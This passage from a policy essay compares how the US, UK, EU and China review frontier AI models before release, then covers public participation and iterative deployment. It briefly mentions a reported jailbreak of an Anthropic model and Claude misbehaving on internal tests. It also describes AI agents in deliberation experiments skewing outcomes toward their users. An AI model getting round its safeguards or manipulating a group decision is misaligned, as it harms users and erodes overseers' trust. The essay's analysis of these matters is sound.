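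The other is a voluntary framework for cooperation with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the definition. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

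The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to selected companies, though news reports often described them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected companies on 1 June and to everyone on 1 August, the government would get access in May. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be within the order's terms.

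Ten days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not provide its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign persons. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this as an unprecedented use of export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from public access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, apparently prompted the decision, and that the decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

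On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI had in effect waited 12 days for permission that the order did not require.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

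In early August, an official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe its contents, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. The White House did not plan to publish it and would give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Morning Dispatch's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies that had not attended the briefings might not volunteer because they did not know what they would be agreeing to.

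The known parts of Trump's AI framework let developers submit closed models, whose weights they keep to themselves, for review under agreed security terms. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it leaves out the releases that developers cannot reverse.

In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of reviews or reveal who had taken part. Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.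 As of December, outsiders still know about the framework only from the order, press reports and participants' remarks.

CAISI's situation adds to the uncertainty. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent director, and its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. AP also found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research on the safety of AI systems. In October, CAISI and two other agencies issued guidance for developers on handling AI incidents, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes, but this guidance cannot replace a published account of how a particular model performed.

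The administration has meanwhile turned to private auditors. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September, companies agree to have an independent external auditor or evaluator check their safety controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. At a meeting on 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor the company chooses and pays is more independent than the company's own staff, but has a reason to keep its client satisfied.

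### Which government tests first

In September 2026 the White House Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American officials had examined them. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

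Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to a set of US organisations. OpenAI had already let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release early that month. On 22 September, two days before Politico revealed the request, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get access to the new models, but neither company had confirmed this when it was published. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried.

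The restriction did not last long. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its early access after close work with the United States. He added that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any such outcome would last (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra the following month shows that OpenAI, at least, was again sharing models before release.

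The episode shows that voluntary testing can fail however good the evaluator is. AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and it lost access to a major one. An evaluator in another country needs permission from both the developer and the developer's government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, had warned in June that decisions about access were quietly moving out of open politics and into national security.

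### Legal duties in Europe and China

The European Union relies more on written duties. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet their obligations under the Act either way. The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models and names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

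Developers that sign this chapter must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test such a model. They may skip the independent testing if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they have searched early and found nobody qualified. They must also give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report describing the model, the risks, the safeguards and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, and include any available reports from external evaluators. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. In some cases a developer can send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

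The AI Office receives the developer's reasons for releasing a model, but the developer can launch without its approval. After launch, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. This gives officials real power over a hosted service but much less over weights that people have already downloaded.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The company tests the service itself or hires a third party, then submits the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can run its own tests. A 2024 technical standard called for a bank of at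 least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the answers to a sample of them had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

These tests mostly cover content, including content that the Chinese government considers politically harmful. A model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The rules also exempt development and use that do not involve offering a service to the public in China, so they are not a general check on building or running a powerful model.

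| | AISI | US framework | EU Code of Practice | China's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | No, on paper | Signing is optional; the underlying law binds | Yes, for many public services |
| Who examines the model? | AISI's staff | Federal agencies | Developer and external evaluators; the AI Office gets a report | Developer or hired tester, then the regulator |
| Main concern | Severe risks, including cyberattacks | Cyber capabilities | Four named severe risks | Content and public order |
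| Can officials stop a launch? | No | Not under the order | Not beforehand, though they can act later | Yes |

China has the strongest power to block a release, but that power is less useful because its test is the least suited to the dangers that worry supporters of review in the West. The EU's rules cover those dangers more fully but let the developer decide whether to launch.

### Political leverage

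The most serious objection to government review is that officials can use it to reward friends and punish opponents. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of President Trump, points out that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, when the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February. It also imagines the government choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee, which voters might never learn because the rules are unpublished.

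Critics on the right have a similar worry. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The James Madison Institute argued that any regulatory choke point, however well intended, would become a tool of political power for a later administration.

Supporters of review reply that such abuse calls for better rules, not for leaving the decision to companies. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to create a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight in a civilian agency,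 where people can see and question it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

Existing law already offers some protection. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully impose a permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. But the government restricted Anthropic's models under existing export-control law, and OpenAI agreed to a limited launch without an order. A company that depends on the government for contracts and goodwill may not want to go to court over a two-week delay. It can even be worse off without a formal licensing law, because an informal request comes with no deadline or written reasons that a judge could examine.

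### Reviewing one danger closely

The American order defines its covered models by their cyber capabilities, so it might never cover a model that is poor at hacking but could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service sees American policy shifting from safety, such as making models act in line with human values, towards security against threats like cyberattacks. Harms such as unfair treatment of job applicants are even further from the order's focus on cyber capabilities.

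Cybersecurity is a good place to begin because governments have secret knowledge of it and networks of their own to defend. A test like Zero Energy also has a clear result, since the model either obtains the password hash or does not. But officials may treat a model that has passed the cyber review as safe in general. The accord partly addresses this risk by asking companies to monitor biological and chemical risks and alignment as well, though the auditors check those areas rather than the government.

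A regulator could choose which models to review by setting a public threshold of computing power used in training, which a developer can know before training begins. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* calls this a screen and not a definition of risk, because more efficient methods and later training that uses little computing power can make a model dangerous without taking it over the threshold. It recommends adding tests of dangerous capabilities and checks on important changes after training, whether the first threshold is public or secret. These additions would catch more models than a cyber benchmark alone, but they would also mean more work for a testing centre that has $10 million a year.

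### Power to block

Neither AISI nor an external evaluator can stop a release, so a developer can receive an alarming report and go ahead. The American order denies the government formal power to block a release, and California's SB 53 does not give the state a veto either. Defenders of voluntary testing answer that findings still matter, because a company that ignores a serious warning risks embarrassment and lawsuits if the harm occurs. This deterrent works best when someone will eventually publish the warning.

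Both of the leading American developers have proposed going further, at least in part. OpenAI called for mandatory testing in June 2026, and by August it had also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to AP. Mandatory testing would cover companies that would otherwise decline to take part. It would not by itself let testers block a release, since a law could require a developer to submit a model for testing but still allow it to release the model the next day.

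On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block the model. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic later admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

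Requiring the government to go to court addresses much of the worry about political leverage, because officials would have to produce evidence and a judge could reject it. It also puts the burden of proof on the government, which knows the model less well than the developer does. If a model were probably but not certainly dangerous, officials might be unable to prove that a catastrophe was imminent until it was too late to prevent it. Requiring developers to prove that their models are safe before release could instead delay useful models whose safety nobody yet knows how to prove. Compared with that rule, Anthropic's bill lowers the risk of an unjustified ban but raises the risk of a harmful release.

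### The cost of waiting

Review takes time, and competitors may release their own models in the meantime. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits on release could slow domestic innovation and let Chinese rivals win the competition to develop and sell models. The voluntary framework does not bind those rivals, and a Chinese developer has little reason to submit an open model to Washington. While a useful model is under review, users also go without it, including defenders who would have used it to find flaws in their own systems.

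The delays so far have been short. OpenAI's general launch of GPT-5.6 came about two weeks late. Even the 90 days in the draft order would have been half the time that testers of GPT-4 received. Early access for trusted partners can also reduce the harm from a delay, because defenders start using the model during the review.

A review quick enough to satisfy developers may be too quick to find much. The Congressional Research Service lists insufficient time among the likely gaps in the American scheme. If some dangerous capabilities take two months to discover, as GPT-4's tester reported, a 30-day review will miss them however independent the reviewers are. Evaluators could start earlier by testing checkpoints from training, as OpenAI's new agreements allow. This would give them more time without delaying the launch, provided they repeated the important tests on the finished model.

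## The case for including affected people and the public

An external evaluator can find out whether a model is able to break into a well-defended network, and a government can identify which real networks are at risk. Neither finding settles how much danger is worth accepting for a more useful model, or who should bear it. Supporters of wider participation want the people affected to help decide both.

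In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and that a few executives and officials now make such choices in private. Testing a model cannot show whether Altman is right about this trade.

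Austin also cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards are put in place. The poll shows that many people dislike the present arrangement, but not what they would choose after hearing about the downsides of a pause. For this reason, many supporters of participation prefer methods in which people discuss a question before answering it.

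Another argument is that people who bear a risk have a claim to a say in it. A customer who distrusts a model can decline to buy it, but someone who gets a phone call in a cloned voice never had that choice. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) points out that other fields already recognise such claims. When the Indian state acquires land for a private company's project with a public purpose, 80% of the affected families must consent. The Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources, requires the informed consent of the indigenous peoples and local communities whose traditional knowledge others want to use.

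Affected people may also know about harms that experts miss. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in logistics, farming and medicine in which frontline users uncovered risks that developers might not have seen. Those systems had specific tasks and users. There is less evidence for general-purpose models, which are used in many settings. A nurse may know how a hospital would misuse such a model but have no better idea than anyone else of what it would do in a bank.

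### Who has a claim to take part

| Group | What its members can contribute | How to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Which tasks they rely on the model for, and how it fails them | Open invitation, with places kept for new and occasional users |
| Workers whose jobs change | How employers would really use the model, and what time to prepare would be worth | Unions and professional bodies, with random selection among workers who have neither |
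| People harmed by misuse | How fraud, harassment or impersonation unfolds, and which protections came too late | Victims' organisations and support services |
| Downstream businesses, which build on the model | What breaks when a model changes or disappears, and which safeguards they can run themselves | Trade associations, with places for small firms |
| Speakers of poorly served languages | Errors and unsafe answers that tests in English do not reveal | Community organisations, meeting in person where few people are online |
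| People in other countries | Local laws, conflicts and customs that change what a model can damage | Random selection across countries, or national bodies |

Affected groups want different things. A small software firm may want the model released next week, while an organisation for fraud victims may want identity checks that would take two months to build. A developer that picks the participants can therefore influence the outcome before the deliberation begins.

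An open invitation to take part is cheap and can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, but it attracts people who already care about the subject. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some research teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was associated with more enthusiasm for how AI models behave.

Random selection, as in a citizens' assembly, corrects for this if organisers also balance the sample by age, income, region and so on. It suits questions about acceptable risk, where the aim is to learn what a cross-section of people would conclude after hearing the arguments. But it can easily miss a small group that would suffer most. If a language community makes up 1% of the population, an assembly of 100 people chosen purely at random has more than a one-in-three chance of including none of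 its members.

Representative bodies such as unions and disability organisations can fill that gap, because they can follow AI for years, employ their own experts and sign confidentiality agreements. But their leaders may not share their members' views, and some of the people most exposed to a new model, such as freelance translators, may have no organisation. A developer could reasonably use a random panel to judge how much risk is acceptable and representative bodies to describe particular harms.

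### From being informed to sharing the decision

People can take part without having any influence. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described an eight-rung ladder of citizen participation in public planning, rising from manipulation through consultation and partnership to citizen control. She regarded the lower rungs as tokenism because they do not redistribute power. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) applies the ladder to AI companies, along with a later five-level scale that Patel and colleagues designed for decisions about data: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower.

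Suppose a developer plans to release a model that can imitate a voice from a short recording. The developer informs people if it publishes a system card that describes the risk. It consults them if it asks fraud victims what worries them and then decides alone. It involves them if a panel meets several times, questions the staff and receives written answers to its recommendations. It collaborates with them if the panel and the staff draft the conditions of release together. It empowers them if the panel can hold the model back until the developer meets those conditions.

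The format of a meeting doesn't determine how much power participants have. Groves and colleagues place citizens' juries, in which a small group hears evidence and reaches a conclusion, among the methods that give citizens power, but a company can run a jury well and still ignore its conclusion. Participants need to know beforehand which decisions are open, who will respond to their conclusions and by when.

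### What developers have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the best-documented experiment in public participation. Anthropic already trained its models on a constitution, a written list of principles that the model uses to judge its own answers, and the experiment tested whether members of the public could write one. They asked about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

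*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which participants voted on each other's statements on Polis, an online platform. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. The 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that training on a constitution could not meet.

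The researchers then used voting patterns to sort the participants into two opinion groups. They scored each statement *s* by multiplying together the estimated probabilities that a member of each group *g* would agree with it:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

They call this score group-aware consensus. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.475. If 86% of both groups agree, it scores about 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so the second statement would have been included and the first left out, despite its majority support.

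*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a step towards more democratic AI but also as a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses that criticism, since a majority cannot outvote a whole opinion group. But it protects only people who vote alike, so a small minority whose members are spread across both groups gets no protection.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers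 had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution, and they did not ask the public what to do when principles conflict.

The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that Anthropic added one principle from it for the Claude 3 models, announced in March 2024. The principle tells the model to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the models' other principles were the same as those Anthropic had published in May 2023.

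OpenAI began by funding outside experiments. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for work on a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow within the law. SiliconANGLE (2023) noted that the grants covered only model behaviour, although OpenAI accepted that other matters, such as economic impact, might benefit from democratic oversight. The programme attracted nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries. The ten winning teams built tools such as video discussions, chatbots that interviewed people about their values, and voting systems that recorded how strongly people felt.

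The teams' results were encouraging about agreement but less so about the stability of opinions. One team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. But a few people in every session thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting overrode them. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a developer that consulted people only once, six months before a release, could not assume they held the same views at launch.

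In *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI compared public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choice. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

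People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, but those rankings reflected one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, and another model's interpretation might have differed. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes to the Model Spec, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, and it acknowledged that a process with so many automated parts might not have enough legitimacy.

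Anthropic has since invited scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups to discuss what good character would mean for an AI system. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports that a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation led staff to give Claude a tool for receiving a reminder of its ethical commitments mid-task. With the tool, Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests, though Anthropic did not yet know whether the reminder or the pause was responsible. Outsiders can evidently supply ideas that a technical team lacks, but Anthropic chose these outsiders, and many of them were experts.

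Groves and colleagues mention two other projects. Meta worked with the consultancy Behavioural Insights on citizens' assemblies about climate misinformation, and Google DeepMind worked with the Royal Society of Arts on a citizens' jury about algorithmic decision-making. Neither project was about the release of a particular model.

All these exercises dealt with how AI should behave, or with broader questions about technology. A participant could influence how a chatbot discusses vaccines, but not whether the company sells a model that finds security flaws. The law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that even a very thorough company constitution makes questions look settled when legislatures and the public should still be debating them. Better public input would not remove that objection as long as the company decides what goes into the constitution.

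### BLOOM, a release that many people shaped

BigScience, a year-long research project with about 1,000 participants, came closer to collective deliberation about a release. It built BLOOM, a multilingual large language model, and its working groups planned both the training and the release. Jernite, Talat and colleagues, who took part, explain in *Social Context of LLMs* (2022) how they tried to reconcile openness with preventing misuse.

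The group wanted researchers and language communities everywhere to be able to study the model, so it decided to publish the weights and code. It first discussed a licence that would ban commercial use. Participants found it hard to define "commercial" and concluded that the distinction often had little to do with the risk of harm, since a charity can use a model to make unfair decisions about people while a company uses one to translate a manual. The group therefore wrote a licence that bans particular uses instead. The list of banned uses drew on the project's documentation of the model, scientific evidence, the draft EU AI Act and the opinions of participants from several disciplines.

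BigScience is the only one of these cases in which a large group helped set the terms of a model's release. It is still a weak example of public participation, because the participants had chosen to join a research project, and the project expected many affected people to examine the model only after its release. Openness was also one of the project's founding values, so participants had far more room to discuss the conditions of release than to propose keeping the weights private. The licence gives the project legal grounds to object to a banned use, but it cannot physically stop anyone who has downloaded the model.

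BigScience was also unusual in having no product to sell. Company staff who wanted to give outsiders the same kind of influence would face pressure to meet a launch date and a sales forecast.

### Participation inside companies

Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked in commercial AI companies, and three were outside experts on participation. Most interviewees thought participation was valuable, but few could describe projects they had worked on. The method they mentioned most often was consulting outsiders, usually subject experts rather than members of the public.

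The interviewees said that participation took time and money, that nobody was clearly responsible for it, and that companies saw little reason to publish what they had learned. General-purpose models made participation even harder, because staff could not tell participants where people would use the model. One interviewee recalled an unfocused discussion of AI's benefits and harms that the company did not find useful. Another said that colleagues had told them to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Groves and colleagues concluded that the companies' scattered efforts gave participants no power to decide anything.

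Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common participation is. But the researchers looked for people interested in the subject and still found few examples, which suggests that participation was rare. The interviews took place before Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments. Companies have done more since then, but in each of those experiments the company still decided what to do with the results.

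*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares official advice with ordinary practice. The researchers read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and campaign groups. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended participation as a way to rebalance decision-making power, and 22 as a way to anticipate risks. They then surveyed 130 people who develop AI systems and interviewed ten of them.

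| What practitioners reported | Share of the 130 |
|---|---|
| They involved outsiders to understand their needs | 58% |
| They did so to give affected people some control | 11% |
| Their system affects the general public | 28% |
| They involved the general public | 4% |
| Their system affects people who do not use it | 32% |
| They involved such people | 11% |

Kallina and colleagues found no significant evidence that practitioners were more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it. Outsiders mostly tested prototypes or judged whether a product was easy to use. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its intended users or other affected people. One said they had warned managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group, but the managers cared only about the company's reputation.

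Most respondents came from a general online research panel and worked in many industries, so these percentages do not describe frontier developers in particular. They do show that advice alone has had limited effect. The timing of participation matters less for a release decision than for a product's design, because release is decided late. A panel that first meets a month before launch could still recommend a delay if the company were willing to consider one.

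### Speed, expertise and appearances

The most common practical objection is that participation is too slow for an industry that releases new models every few weeks. A good citizens' assembly can take months to recruit, brief and convene. Supporters can answer that a developer need not convene a new assembly for every model. A standing panel could meet throughout the year and agree in advance on the kinds of harm that would justify a delay. It would then have to judge only what had changed in each new model.

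A standing panel costs both the developer and the panel's members money. Mushkani and colleagues held four workshops in Montréal with 20 participants, one of whom said that monthly meetings would be possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel. If a company does not pay for these things, it will hear mostly from people who have spare time. A panel costs little compared with training a frontier model, so expense is a better reason to limit a panel's size than to go without one.

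Another objection is that the subject is too technical for the public. Anthropic's experiment gives this some support, because its pilots produced unusable data until the researchers screened out people who had not read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family. But someone who has never read about AI can still lose a job to it, so the screening excluded people with a stake in the outcome. Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching and more time for discussion when participants know little about AI.

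Participants don't need to understand how training works to judge a clearly explained trade-off. For example, if a model helps small companies find security flaws but also helped an unskilled attacker in tests, a panel could consider whether its developer should first release it only to people whose identity the developer has checked. A question such as "How should AI benefit society?" is too vague to produce an answer as useful. The panel would still depend on experts for the facts, and on the developer for facts that only the developer has, some of which may be too confidential to share.

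Companies can also easily use participation for show, which its supporters call "participation washing". An interviewee told Groves and colleagues how a company could consult a few Black people, report that they had no objection and describe itself as responsible. This is a serious objection to a bad process, and supporters largely share it. A company can make a sham harder by letting an independent organisation choose the participants and publish their recommendations, and by promising a written answer to each one. These steps do not force the company to agree, but they let outsiders see which recommendations it rejected and why.

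Participants in the Montréal workshops wanted to go further, arguing that the communities that bear the consequences should hold decision-making power. The study's researchers included a community veto in their proposed process. The 20 participants were researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates, so their views don't establish that affected communities in general want a veto or would have time to use one.

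### A product without a clear constituency

A veto is easiest to organise when officials can list the people affected. They can count the families on a piece of land and check whether 80% agree, but nobody can list everyone affected by a model that is available worldwide and that other companies build into thousands of products. If every affected community could block a release, almost every model would be blocked, including some that other communities badly wanted. A vote limited to Americans would leave people elsewhere living with a decision they had no part in.

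*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of frontier developers and national governments. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with similar aims, calls for community assemblies and global deliberation to become central to international AI governance. If people had equal access to the process, random selection across countries would give a person in Lagos the same chance of a seat as a person in California. It would also avoid relying on governments that do not represent their citizens.

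A global assembly would be better suited to setting broad limits than to judging individual launches. It could say how fast development should go or which risks need an international agreement, and smaller panels could apply those conclusions to particular models. The assembly would need interpreters, local organisers and some way to reach people without internet access, which the teams that OpenAI funded found very hard. In the Philippines, one of those teams also had trouble transcribing discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon because speech recognition software handled those languages poorly.

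The global assembly would also need someone to carry out its conclusions. Its independence from governments would protect it from their interests, but it would also mean that the assembly couldn't enforce its decisions. However well designed it was, the assembly would only be advisory unless developers promised in advance to follow its decisions or states gave those decisions legal force.

### AI agents as representatives

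Some researchers now hope to overcome the limits of time and scale by having AI agents deliberate for people. Anthis, Burke and colleagues at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind tested this with 746 Americans in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026). An agent interviewed each participant about an AI safety topic and then argued for their views in a discussion with other agents. Another agent then drafted a policy from the discussion, dividing a budget among four priorities.

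Each participant also tried two alternatives. In one, they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents. In the other, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy without a discussion. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated taking part directly at 7.6, the agent representative at 6.9 and the single system at 6.1. The agent representative thus closed about half of the gap between the single system and direct participation. It closed 68% of the gap on a satisfaction questionnaire and 82% on perceived fairness.

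These are good results for a short interview, but nobody in the experiment deliberated with other people. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agent representatives with a discussion among humans. Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure, because a person can be pleased with a representative who argued badly.

The researchers found a more serious problem in 5,947 simulated discussions, in which the agents represented AI-generated characters instead of real people. An agent pulled the final budget further towards its character's preferences if the character had told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later, or if they were built on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four rival models. In a real process, people who had a better agent or knew how to instruct one could gain more say than their neighbours. About 80% of the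 human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

Agents may also fail to preserve the differences between the people they represent. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents join discussions while their users are away. The site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Within each deliberation, opinions that agents wrote unattended were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649 respectively. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unattended opinions began with the same phrase. Giving an agent a longer profile of its user did not make its opinions more distinctive.

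Only 33 opinions in the comparison came from topic interviews, and the people who gave them may have differed from other users. Still, the pattern suggests that when an agent knows little about a person's view of a subject, it expresses the underlying model's view instead. This would be a particular problem in deciding whether to release a model. If the developer used its own agents, people who opposed the release would have to rely on a model closely related to the one they opposed to represent them.

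Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss confidential information that a company cannot show to the public. But the people the agents represent could not check whether the agents had used it well. The researchers recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it. For example, a developer could have agents interview thousands of people about a planned release, identify where those people disagree, and give those disagreements to a human panel with time to question the company.

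## The case for learning from use, and how much can be foreseen

The people who deliberate before a release, however well chosen, can discuss only the effects that somebody has thought of. Those who favour learning from use see this as a weakness of every kind of prior review. They would put a model into use early, on a small scale at first, and correct mistakes before the model spreads or its successor arrives.

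OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. It releases a model, studies how people use it, and applies the lessons to its safeguards and to later models. Unlike a staged release, this process runs from one model to the next, so a developer can follow it while giving everyone each new model on the first day.

### What supporters expect to learn

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, argues that putting models into use helps the company learn about safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and brings people the benefits of AI sooner. The argument depends on OpenAI's expectation that AI will progress through a long series of systems, each more useful than the last. The company once expected a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to systems that changed the world. If progress is gradual, working with today's model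 prepares the company for the next one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Supporters can point to things that developers learned only from use. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language models in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most" and that experience had exposed limitations in its tests. OpenAI was selling access to those models, so it had an interest in finding that access helped safety. The claim is still plausible for models with no fixed set of uses.

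Hugh Zhang makes the argument about adaptation most clearly in his 2019 essay for The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He separates destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Knowing about nuclear weapons protects nobody from fallout, so governments have to restrict access to them. But a fake loses much of its power once people know that anyone can make one. Stalin could erase executed rivals from photographs because few people knew about photo editing, whereas thirty years of Photoshop have made the public sceptical. Zhang considers text generators deceptive and wants their weights released, which would also let researchers check a developer's claims and build on its work.

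Research on GPT-2, the model Zhang was writing about, supports this only in part. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that highlights unexpected words in a text, which raised untrained people's accuracy at spotting generated text from 54% to 72%. But when researchers at Cornell University showed people generated news stories, many who noticed errors explained them away because the story seemed plausible. People can learn to be sceptical, but they may need tools and teaching as well as exposure.

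Iterative deployment also works better when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, according to Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who spoke to Nolan (2025) for *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He said that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a great deal from their predecessors. OpenAI accepts part of this, describing lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive. It says that it may limit a riskier model to trusted users or release only what the model has produced.

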